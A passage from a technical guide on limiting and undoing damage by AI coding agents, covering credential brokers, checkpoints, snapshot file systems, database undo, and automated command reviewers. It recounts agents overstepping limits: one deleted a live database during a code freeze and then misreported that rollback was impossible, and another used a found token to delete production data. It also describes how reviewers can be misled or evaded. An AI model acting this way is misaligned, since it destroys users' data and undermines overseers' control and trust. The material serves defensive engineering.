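| Production password in `.env` | About a minute | Anything the account permits, on real data | Use the password until someone changes it |
| Test database with a throwaway password | Sample data to write and maintain; may miss some faults | Read or destroy invented records | Nothing with the password |
| Broker outside the sandbox | A service to build and run; tests may need changes | Send any query the broker accepts | Keep any results the agent sent out, but not connect |

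For integration tests, the test database is almost always the best choice. A broker is worth setting up when a task depends on real records, such as investigating why a customer's order failed. Copying the production password into the sandbox saves an afternoon at most, and a single planted instruction could then expose every customer's data.

### Hiding a credential and limiting its use

An agent can't do much of a developer's work without real access, because it has to push code, call other companies' services and sometimes look at real data. A proxy or broker can provide that access without revealing the credential, but hiding the credential doesn't limit what the agent can do with it.

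Docker keeps the private SSH key on the user's machine. Programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with the key, but they can't read or copy it. A hijacked agent therefore can't steal the key for use after the session ends. During the session, though, it can log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules let it reach, with the same access as the user.

The opposite arrangement, an exposed credential with narrow permissions, can be safer. Suppose `.env` contains a database password, but the password's account can read only a table of product descriptions that are already on the shop's website, so anyone who steals it learns nothing new.

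It makes sense to limit the agent's permissions first and then keep the secret that grants them out of the sandbox. For the failed order, the broker could return one order at a time, leave out the payment details and stop after 20 requests. A hijacked agent could still read 20 orders, but that is a much smaller loss than the whole table. Some jobs are harder to restrict this way. An agent that deploys new versions of the shop needs permission to replace the running program, and that permission also lets it deploy a broken version.

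## Undoing damage to local files and processes

An agent needs permission to change the files it works on, so it can also destroy them. If it does, the user can recover only what a person or program had already copied. Most programmers look for a copy in Git first.

### What Git can restore

Git stores a file's contents when the user adds the file with `git add` or commits it. If an agent runs `rm -rf src/`, `git restore src/` brings back every tracked file in the folder as the user last added or committed it. Later edits are lost, as are untracked files, which nobody has added to Git yet, and ignored files, which the project tells Git to leave out. Zhong and colleagues note that ignored files are often the sensitive or large ones, and a large data file may have no other copy. Git also has no record of anything outside the repository.

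Git keeps the history in `.git`, an ordinary folder inside the project that a command can delete. `rm -rf *` normally leaves it in place, because the shell's asterisk skips names that begin with a dot, but `rm -rf ~/shop` removes both the files and their history. The user can then recover only what they had pushed to another machine or a service such as GitHub.

Codex's default sandbox makes `.git` read-only, so the Git history should survive. OpenAI says this also applies in a worktree, where `.git` may be a file that points to the real Git folder. But the agent can't commit from inside the sandbox, so the latest commit may be hours old. Uncommitted edits are not protected, because the agent can still write to the files themselves.

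Git is especially important to Codex users because the command-line version had no dependable built-in undo in April 2026. *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026), a post on a developer's website, reports that a short-lived experimental `/undo` command caused more problems than it solved. A proposal to roll back files and conversation together was still open. In the meantime, the post recommends using Git deliberately, for example by saving unfinished work before the agent starts.

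### What checkpoints cover

Many other agents save snapshots of the project automatically. Vendors usually call these checkpoints, but they use the name for quite different features. The table compares six of these features, including those of the coding agents Cline and Kilo. The last column covers the case where a shell command deletes the project's files.

| Agent | When it saves | What it saves | After the deletion |
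|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each prompt | Files that its editing tools change | No recovery of the deleted files |
| VS Code | Before each request | Affected workspace files | No reversal of the command |
| Gemini CLI | Before an approved file edit, if the user enables it | All project files | Recovery as of the last saved edit |
| Docker Agent | As the agent runs, if the user enables it | Project files, except ignored ones | Recovery, except of ignored files |
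| Kilo | At every step | Project files, except ignored ones | Recovery, except of ignored files |
| Cline | After every edit or command | All project files, including untracked ones | Recovery |

Claude Code and VS Code make it easy to undo a bad edit to one file, but they protect users less well against larger damage such as a recursive delete, which usually comes from the shell. Anthropic says that rewinding in Claude Code can't undo changes made by shell commands. Rewinding also skips links and usually doesn't restore edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them after about 30 days.

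According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, the edits that VS Code lists as "pending" are already on the disk, and the list leaves out changes from terminal commands and scripts. The list is therefore not a safety barrier, though it is easy to mistake for one.

Cline, Kilo, Gemini CLI and Docker Agent avoid some of these gaps by saving the whole project. Cline commits all the files to a shadow repository, a second Git repository separate from the user's own. It tells users that the harm from a mistake "drops to nearly zero", so they can let the agent work without approval. This is nearly true for files in the project but wrong for files elsewhere and for stolen secrets. Cline also suggests turning checkpoints off if they slow down a very large repository, though users may have the most to lose in a repository of that size.

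Google's *Checkpointing* explains that Gemini CLI takes a snapshot of the entire project when a user approves a file edit. A later `rm` may not trigger a snapshot, but the earlier one still contains the deleted files. However, the snapshots are stored in the user's home directory, so the command that wiped a user's Mac would have deleted them too.

Kilo saves at every step but lets the user return only to a point just before one of their messages. Undoing a deletion therefore also undoes everything else the agent did in that response. Docker's snapshots don't work outside a Git repository.

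Copilot in the terminal is harder to classify because GitHub describes two designs. In one, rewinding restores only the files Copilot changed and leaves the user's later edits alone. It skips files over 10 MB and saves nothing for a turn in which more than 500 files change, so it would not undo a mass deletion like the one in September. In the other, described on a separate page, rewinding returns the whole workspace to an earlier state. That undoes changes made by shell commands, but it also reverts the user's own edits, deletes any newer files and can't be undone. A warning about the second design still appears on the page that describes the first. Until GitHub resolves the inconsistency, users should copy anything they want to keep before rewinding.

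Undo features can also have faults. Cursor describes its checkpoints as snapshots of the agent's changes, not the user's. In *Critical Data Loss Bug*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply to a user's report acknowledges that undo sometimes deletes files instead of reverting them, and advises users to commit before rolling anything back.

### Saving files, processes or both

Checkpoints of this kind cover only files. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems and found that workspace checkpoints generally leave out the memory of running programs, active services, installed system software and files outside the workspace. Saving more than the project's files takes a different kind of snapshot.

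A copy-on-write file system such as Btrfs can snapshot a large folder almost instantly because the snapshot at first shares all its data with the live files. When a program changes a file, the file system writes the new data elsewhere and keeps the old data for the snapshot. Docker can save a container's writable layer as a new image, which takes longer the more the container has changed. A virtual-machine snapshot saves the machine's memory, including its running programs. Some systems also save the disk in the same snapshot, but Firecracker does not, so the disk needs a separate one.

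Dong and colleagues compared these methods in their DeltaBox paper, first released in May 2026. The last three rows of the table are averages from their tests, and the other rows are typical ranges.

| Method | Files | Processes | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Yes | No | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s |
| Copying the folder | Yes | No | 100 ms to 10 s | 100 ms to 10 s |
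| Docker image of the container | Yes | No | 50 ms to 10 s | 1 to 10 s |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Yes | No | 10 to 100 ms | 10 ms to 1 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | No | Yes | 200 ms to 2 s | 120 to 700 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Yes | Yes | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

For undoing a single deletion, the time to save matters more than the time to restore, because nobody knows in advance which command will do the damage. At E2B's speed, saving after each of 300 commands would add more than five minutes to a session. At DeltaBox's speed, the saves would take about three seconds in total, and they wouldn't lengthen the session because DeltaBox saves while the agent is waiting for the model's next response.

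DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the researchers' tests, an average step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. After each step, DeltaBox makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top. It also makes a frozen copy of the agent's process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes it. To go back, DeltaBox switches to the earlier file layers, starts a new process from the frozen copy and holds that process until both it and the files are ready.

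DeltaBox's snapshots include only the files in the task's repository. If an agent breaks a system library elsewhere in the virtual machine, DeltaBox can't restore it, but a snapshot of the whole machine can.

### When files go back but processes don't

Suppose a project's test database runs as a server on the developer's machine and keeps its data files in the workspace. The agent deletes a table, and the user restores the files from a snapshot. The server is still running, with newer data in memory. It may report that the restored table doesn't exist, or write its newer data into the older files and corrupt them. Restoring only the server's memory causes the opposite problem, because the memory is then older than the files.

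The usual remedy is to stop such programs before restoring the files and restart them afterwards. For a small web server this takes a few seconds, and the user loses only what was in memory, such as a debugging session. For a long-running agent it can take much longer. When Dong and colleagues restored the files from a copy and rebuilt the agent's process by repeating its earlier commands, each rollback took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying the files took only 4% of that time.

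The agent's conversation can also stop matching the files. If the user restores yesterday's files but keeps the current conversation, the conversation still includes the model's fix to `cart.js`, and the model may build on a fix that is no longer there. Claude Code and Cline let the user restore the files and conversation together.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the agent itself decide when to return to an earlier state. Their system restores the workspace files, including deleted ones, and the conversation to the same earlier point. It then adds a summary of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. With both models, agents that could rewind completed more tasks than agents that carried on from the current state or started over with notes.

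Agents could notice problems more easily in the benchmark than in ordinary work, because after each submission they received a description of the first requirement they had failed to meet. An agent that deletes a user's only copy of a file may get no such message, and most agents in the reports of real damage carried on as though nothing had happened.

### Rolling back only after an error

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) takes the decision away from the agent. Its design borrows from database transactions, in which either all the changes in a group take effect or none do.

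The sandbox first sorts each command into one of three classes. Commands it considers safe, such as `ls`, run immediately. It blocks known destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`. For everything else, such as `pip install`, it copies the workspace before running the command. When the command ends, the sandbox checks its exit code, which is zero for success and any other number for an error. If there was an error, it restores the copy; otherwise, it keeps the changes and discards the copy.

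This works well for an installation that fails halfway, but not for a mistaken deletion. `rm -rf src/` returns zero when it succeeds, so unless the blocklist covers that command, the sandbox accepts the deletion and discards the only remaining copy of the files.

The harmful version of `make clean && make` shows how arbitrary the result can be. `make clean` deletes the source code, `make` probably fails because there is nothing left to compile, and the error makes the sandbox restore everything. If the agent had run `make clean` alone, the files would have stayed deleted. The rule can also undo useful work. `npm test` returns an error when a test fails, so the sandbox would remove any report the tests had written, which the agent needs to find the fault.

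Yan reports that the sandbox succeeded in all 20 attempts in each of four categories: running safe commands, blocking commands on its blocklist, rolling back failed commands and keeping valid changes. None of the categories covers a harmful command that is missing from the blocklist and runs without failing, so the scores don't measure the most important weakness.

Copying a 250 MB workspace lengthened a package installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these times imply 39%. A larger project would take longer to copy, though a copy-on-write snapshot could remove most of the delay. More seriously, the sandbox discards the copy before anyone has looked at the result.

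### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps the original files until the user has had a chance to review the changes. It sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. The agent reads a file's real contents unless it has already changed them. The first time the agent changes a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and applies the change there. Every later command reads the changed version, so tests and builds run normally.

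If `make clean` deletes `src/`, YoloFS hides the folder from the agent but leaves it on the disk. It also records the deletion in a journal, which lists every file the agent has created, replaced, deleted or renamed. The journal is stored on the disk, so YoloFS can rebuild the agent's view after a crash.

When a command ends, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and shows the agent which files the command affected. If the agent expected to delete `build/` but sees that `src/` is gone, it can return to the previous snapshot. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

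At the end of the session, the user reviews the combined changes and can commit them, drop them or leave them for later. The real files change only when the user commits, and the agent can't do that itself. Shell commands get the same treatment as edits, unlike in VS Code's list of pending changes.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so by default YoloFS prompts the user before a command accesses the home directory outside the project, and names the file. It doesn't save running processes, so returning to an earlier snapshot could still leave a database server out of sync with its files.

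Frequent snapshots don't slow YoloFS down much. In a test based on real changes to the Linux kernel, it was about as fast as an ordinary file system until the final commit, which took 3.5 seconds longer for more than 100,000 files. The main practical limit is that it runs only on Linux.

### Whether agents notice the damage

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did harm. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Some of the commands were short scripts that the agent could read, while others were compiled programs without source code. The researchers ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS and did not tell it to look for damage.

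Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the harm happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it examined the compiled program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in 8 tasks. When a code style checker deleted two files, the agent remarked that this was unusual for such a tool and undid the deletion.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them because they seemed to fit the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder. In another, an installer reset the project's settings and its `.env` file. In the third, a repair tool overwrote two settings files. The real files were still intact in all three, so a user could have rejected the changes.

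The test didn't include users, so it doesn't show how many would have done so. These changes also looked the most reasonable, and a tired reviewer might accept them for the same reason the agent did. Every project contained hidden damage, so the tasks don't show how often an agent would undo a legitimate change that merely looked odd. The projects were also small, with no more than 41 lines of code each. A list of three changed files is easy to check, but a real installation may change thousands.

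A second test, of 112 routine tasks, partly addresses that concern. Each task was a single operation, such as copying, searching or deleting files inside or outside the project. Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and with YoloFS the user had to respond 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Codex without YoloFS did just as well, completing 100% of the tasks with 0.4 responses per task.

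The reduction in prompts is smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted permission requests but not the final review of the changes. It would be even smaller today, because auto mode is now Claude Code's default. The better reason to use this approach comes from the first test, which shows that an agent can often recognize damage from a list of changed files even when the command looked harmless.

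### One deleted project, five set-ups

Suppose the user last committed the project in `~/shop` yesterday and pushed the commit to GitHub. Today they have edited eight files and created two more without committing anything. The project also contains `data/orders.csv`, a file of sample orders that took a week to prepare. Git ignores it, and there is no other copy. The agent tries to clear a temporary folder but deletes the whole project, including `.git`.

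| Set-up | Yesterday's version | Today's work | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection (no Git, no backup) | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Git only | Recoverable from GitHub | Lost | Lost |
| Container with the project mounted | Recoverable from GitHub | Lost | Lost |
| Disposable copy | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Staging | Safe | Safe | Safe |

With no protection, the user loses everything, because `rm` doesn't move files to the trash. With Git, the user can recover everything up to yesterday evening, but only because they had pushed the commit. If the only history had been in `.git`, they would have lost everything in this case too.

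The mounted container does no better than Git alone, because the agent deletes the user's real project.

If the agent works in a disposable copy, the user loses only the work the agent hadn't yet exported. But if the copy is a fresh clone, the agent has to start from yesterday's version and can't run any test that needs the sample orders. Copying the whole folder into the container solves both problems, but it also copies any passwords in `.env`.

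Staging protects today's files and the data file while the agent works on them, until the user commits the changes. Before then, the agent or the user can return to the snapshot from just before the deletion and keep the agent's earlier work. Most people would notice the deletion of an entire project when reviewing the changes, but they could easily miss one deleted data file in a list of 300 changes, and committing that list would delete the file permanently.

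Checkpoints would improve the second and third set-ups to different degrees, depending on the tool. Cline's should restore both today's work and the data file, while Kilo's should restore only today's work. Claude Code's could at most restore files that its own editing tools had changed. Before starting the agent, a user who has none of these can protect today's work by committing and pushing it, and the data file by copying it to a disk that the agent can't write to.

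## Damage to remote systems

Suppose the agent in `~/shop` also has access to the shop's live database and drops the table of customer orders. Restoring the project from a snapshot brings back every file but not the table, because the table was never on the user's machine.

### Why a local rollback can't reach a server

A local snapshot contains the state of one machine. Restoring the user's files from it does not change the state of a remote database server or cloud provider, which is stored separately.

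The database's own rollback command may also come too late, since it can only cancel changes that the database hasn't yet committed, or made permanent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) updated a small test database through an existing agent tool. The tool committed each change before returning a result, so a later `ROLLBACK` had nothing to cancel. A cloud volume is a disk rented in a provider's data center, and only the provider can restore it once it's deleted. Even the provider can't undo a sent message or a leaked key, because other people already have a copy.

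Restoring only the local state can make matters worse. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the user rolls back the local files, the changes remain but the report disappears, so the user loses the list of what to repair. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests an access key and then returns to a point before the request. It requests and uses a second key, while the first stays active with no local record of it.

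An agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can also repeat an action it has already taken. Many services recognize a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent may write the request again with a new number. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence*, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent made a second transfer in all 10 trials that restored an earlier checkpoint after the first transfer, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. The researchers timed the restore to fall just after the transfer, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It does suggest checking the remote system before letting a restored agent continue.

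### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the programs its agent writes. According to Nolan's (2025) Fortune report, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, the project was under a "code and action freeze" intended to prevent changes to production systems. The agent had also been told not to proceed without human approval and, as SFist (2025) reports, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

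When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and "panicked" in response to empty queries. That is poor evidence of the cause, since a model can generate a plausible explanation without a reliable record of why it acted. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data himself. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that included database changes.

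Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands. Separation matters most of the three changes because an agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, even if it ignores every instruction.

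### Backups that disappeared with the data

In late April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company, Railway, reports that the agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume with a single request. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task required.

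Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used deleted them immediately. Backups belonging to the customer, PocketOS, also disappeared. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said they were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable. Either way, PocketOS had no backup it could restore by itself, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

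Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the data but restored it within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

Customers can't count on such a rescue. Earlier that month, another customer lost a volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface and to the backups.

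The delay doesn't cover commands inside the database. Another customer, docrocket-mad, ran `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, which deletes a whole group of tables, and asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. According to the accepted answer, the volume itself was intact, so Railway couldn't reverse the command without a backup the customer had made or scheduled. Nobody in the thread mentions an agent, but an agent with the database password could run the same command.

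A dependable backup therefore has to be stored where the agent's credentials can't delete it, preferably under a separate account or with another provider. This was good advice before coding agents existed. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's systems. Copies in other regions didn't prevent the loss, but the fund still had its data because it kept a backup with a third party (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, 2024).

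### Running first and undoing later

Restoring a whole database from a backup discards every change made since the backup, so reversing only the agent's changes would lose less. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a system that runs an agent's action first and lets the user undo it after seeing the result. They argued that people can judge a result more easily than the code that produces it.

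For each call to a service, GoEx looks up a reverse call or has a language model write one. It records whether the reverse call worked, so in principle the model gets each kind of call wrong at most once. A single error could still lose data permanently if the call deletes the only copy of a table, so developers can restrict the agent to calls whose reversals they have supplied themselves. GoEx can also hold a database transaction open until the user accepts or cancels the changes. This makes the undo reliable, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, GoEx limits the agent's permissions.

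The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### How Planarian undoes a database change

Planarian, which Guo and colleagues described in September 2026, builds the undo from recorded data instead of having a model write it. It places a proxy between the agent and the remote database. The proxy replaces the database's usual server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting agents to outside services.

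If the agent sets the price of 40 lamps to zero, the proxy saves the 40 old rows, runs the update, and then records which rows it changed. It does all this in one transaction, so the database can't make the change without also saving the old values. The proxy then adds a compensating action to a log, here an instruction to restore the old rows. If the agent had added rows instead, the compensating action would delete them.

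When Planarian takes a snapshot, it pauses the agent's sandbox, saves the files and running processes, and notes the current position in the log. To roll back, it stops the sandbox, applies the compensating actions recorded since that position, newest first, and restores the local files and processes. The lamp prices and the agent's local report therefore both return to their state at the snapshot. The agent keeps its conversation, and Planarian adds a note that the rollback happened.

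Guo and colleagues measured the added time by replaying recorded agent sessions.

| Tasks | What Planarian could restore | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | Local files and processes | 1% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Local files and processes | Under 3% |
| 50 PostgreSQL database tasks | Local state and the remote database | 3% |

The slowdown is small partly because Planarian, like DeltaBox, can save while the agent waits for the model. Database requests took 1.3 times as long, but they were so short that the delay added less than 0.3% to the total time. Only the last row includes remote undo, and all three rows measure speed rather than how much real damage Planarian would prevent.

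The prototype covers only SQL commands sent through a database MCP server, and it rejects any request it can't undo. Each additional service needs its own undo logic. The proxy also can't intercept requests that don't pass through it. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion with `curl`, a command for making web requests, so a database proxy wouldn't have intercepted it.

Rolling back a busy database can also erase other people's changes. If an employee corrects one of the lamp prices before the rollback, restoring the old row erases the correction. Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on, which is reasonable for a test database but often false for a live shop. Waghmare and Sufi tested a safer form of undo that changes a row only if nobody has touched it since the agent did. When someone had, the undo kept the newer value. A person then has to decide what the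 row should contain.

### Holding actions back

Some remote actions can wait until the agent has finished. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox and checks the whole task before releasing them. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they could leak the key.

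In 45 risky test tasks, Cordon stopped every harmful action before it took effect, while strategies modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Holding back an action works well for messages, but less well when the agent needs the service's reply to continue. Cordon has no special way to recall a message after releasing it.

### Sorting remote actions by what can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi call an action fully restorable if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or program undoing the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes, but three groups are enough to choose a precaution.

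| Group | Example | What an undo leaves behind | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Deleting a volume that the provider keeps for 48 hours | An outage until someone restores it | Delayed deletion |
| Reversible at a cost | Dropping a table that has an hourly backup | Up to an hour of lost orders, and an outage | Backups the agent's credentials can't reach |
| Irreversible | Leaking a key | Whatever an attacker has already copied or changed | Keeping the key away from the agent; replacing it at once after a leak |
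| Irreversible | Emailing every customer | Customers who have read the message | Approval beforehand |

The user has to cancel a leaked key at the service that issued it, because deleting it from a file doesn't disable it. The user then has to update every program that relied on it with a new key. Canceling the old key prevents further use of it, but an attacker will still have any customer records they already downloaded.

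The same action can be reversible or irreversible depending on how the service handles it. Before Railway changed its rules, deleting a volume was reversible from the dashboard but irreversible through the API. Owners can therefore make many actions safer before an agent starts work by turning on delayed deletion or arranging a separate backup. A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, so the service should notify a person, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to shorten the delay.

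### Where a person's decision still matters

Asking for approval adds little when the user can easily undo the action, especially since people tend to approve dangerous commands after many prompts. Approval is much more useful before an irreversible action on a remote system, such as emailing every customer. Restoring a snapshot can't unsend the email, and whether to send it may depend on something the agent doesn't know about, such as a promise the user made by phone that morning.

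Asking only about actions that are hard to undo may not reduce the number of prompts as much as hoped. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs under a policy based on their classes. The policy would have produced 1,904 prompts, about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The runs came from benchmarks for general assistants. Coding agents work more on local files, so they should trigger fewer prompts, but the study didn't test this.

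The prompt also has to show what the command could damage. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume contained the operation name `volumeDelete` and a long identifier. A user asked to approve it couldn't have told from the text whether the volume held test data or data the whole business depended on. A useful prompt would show the volume's name and environment, whether a backup exists, and how long the deletion can be undone.

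Codex's rule that tools labeled as destructive always need approval covers some of these actions. According to OpenAI's documentation of May 2026, the rule applies even if the tool also has a "read-only" label. But a destructive tool may lack the "destructive" label. Waghmare and Sufi compared tools' own labels with the classes in their registry and found differences for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 of these, the tool's labels implied that no approval was needed, while the registry's classes required it. The registry is a draft made with AI help, and a human reviewer, also working with AI suggestions, agreed with only 75 of 148 ratings. These judgments are therefore unsettled, and the comparison doesn't establish how many labels are wrong.

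The rule for labeled tools wouldn't apply to a `curl` command like the one in the PocketOS case. Codex's default sandbox blocks network access, so it would still stop that command and request approval. But if the user turns on automatic review, a model answers eligible requests instead of the user, including requests to change something through a connected app. Users who want to decide about irreversible actions themselves need to keep the default setting, which sends the requests to them.

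## Automated review of commands

A model can review commands without fatigue, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers it stopped far more of the dangerous ones than people did. But it can stop only the actions that the harness sends to it, and it must judge them using only the information the harness provides. OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices about which actions to send and what information to provide.

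### Where the reviewer sits

Suppose the agent in `~/shop` is about to run the tests, delete the folder `data/` and upload a log to an outside server. In Codex, the tests and the deletion stay inside the workspace, so they run in the sandbox without review. The upload needs the network, so the agent must make a boundary request, which goes to the user by default. Auto-review, a setting that OpenAI released in April 2026, sends the request to a second Codex agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

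Claude Code's auto mode sends all three commands to its reviewer, unless the user's rules already determine the outcome. Auto mode works with or without a sandbox. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it in March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and later did the same for all other plans. Since version 2.1.302, however, scripts that run Claude Code unattended start in Manual mode, where a call that needs approval fails unless a rule or another program approves it.

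| | Auto-review in Codex | Auto mode in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off (spring 2026) | On for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions (November 2026) |
| Reviews | Boundary requests, and calls to connected apps that need approval | Shell commands, web requests, file changes outside the project, work given to subagents |
| Skips | Whatever the sandbox allows | Reading, and most file edits in the project |
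| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results | User's messages, most tool calls, the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions |
| After repeated blocks | Ends the turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Returns to approval prompts after 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |

Auto mode can therefore stop the deletion of `data/`, which Auto-review never reviews. But a mistake by auto mode's reviewer can do more damage if the user hasn't turned on the sandbox, because every command it approves then runs with the user's full privileges. In Codex, only the small share of commands that leave the sandbox run with those privileges.

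### What happened to 10,000 actions in Codex

Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280, and the reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests, so Auto-review cut interruptions by a factor of 240 in this example.

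This measures convenience. It doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions did harm, or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed ones damaged a project. The proportions also depend on the sandbox's settings and the kind of work.

To measure false blocks, OpenAI gave the reviewer requests that its employees had manually approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. Its false-block rate on such requests is therefore at most about 1%, since employees may have approved some of the blocked requests by mistake.

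Real traffic contained too few dangerous requests to measure the catch rate, so OpenAI relied largely on synthetic ones. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning, caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of actions that followed from prompt injections, but that figure covers only running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It excludes deletion, the harm many users worry about most. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the rate was 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

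When the reviewer denies a request, Codex returns the reason to the agent and tells it not to seek the same result by another route. The user can approve one retry of that exact action with the `/approve` command, but the reviewer still checks the retry and may deny it again. If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox, for instance by letting the agent write to one more folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

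Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. In their tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also don't claim that it protects against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request to cross the sandbox boundary, or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Auto mode's two stages

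Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules. While auto mode is on, it suspends allow rules that would let nearly any code run, such as `python *`, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review. A narrow rule, such as one for `npm test`, still applies. Next, Claude Code lets the agent read files and make ordinary edits in the project without review. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer.

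The review has two stages, as Anthropic explained in its engineering post of March 25, 2026. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and has instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the model blocks an action, it receives the same information in the second stage, with an instruction to reason before deciding. Because only the final instruction differs, the system can reuse most of the work from the first stage, so the second needs little additional computation.

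Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real overeager actions) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions the first has blocked, so it can turn a block into an approval but never the reverse. It removes most of the false blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through.

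The value of that trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 calls in 10,000 are overeager. The first stage alone would miss fewer than one of them on average and block about 850 harmless calls. Both stages together would miss between one and two, and block about 40 harmless calls. One more dangerous action would get through for every 800 or so false blocks avoided. Most developers would probably accept this, since they would soon turn off a reviewer that blocked one harmless call in twelve, but it is much harder to accept when production data is at stake.

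The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, because it represents about 9 of the 52 actions. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

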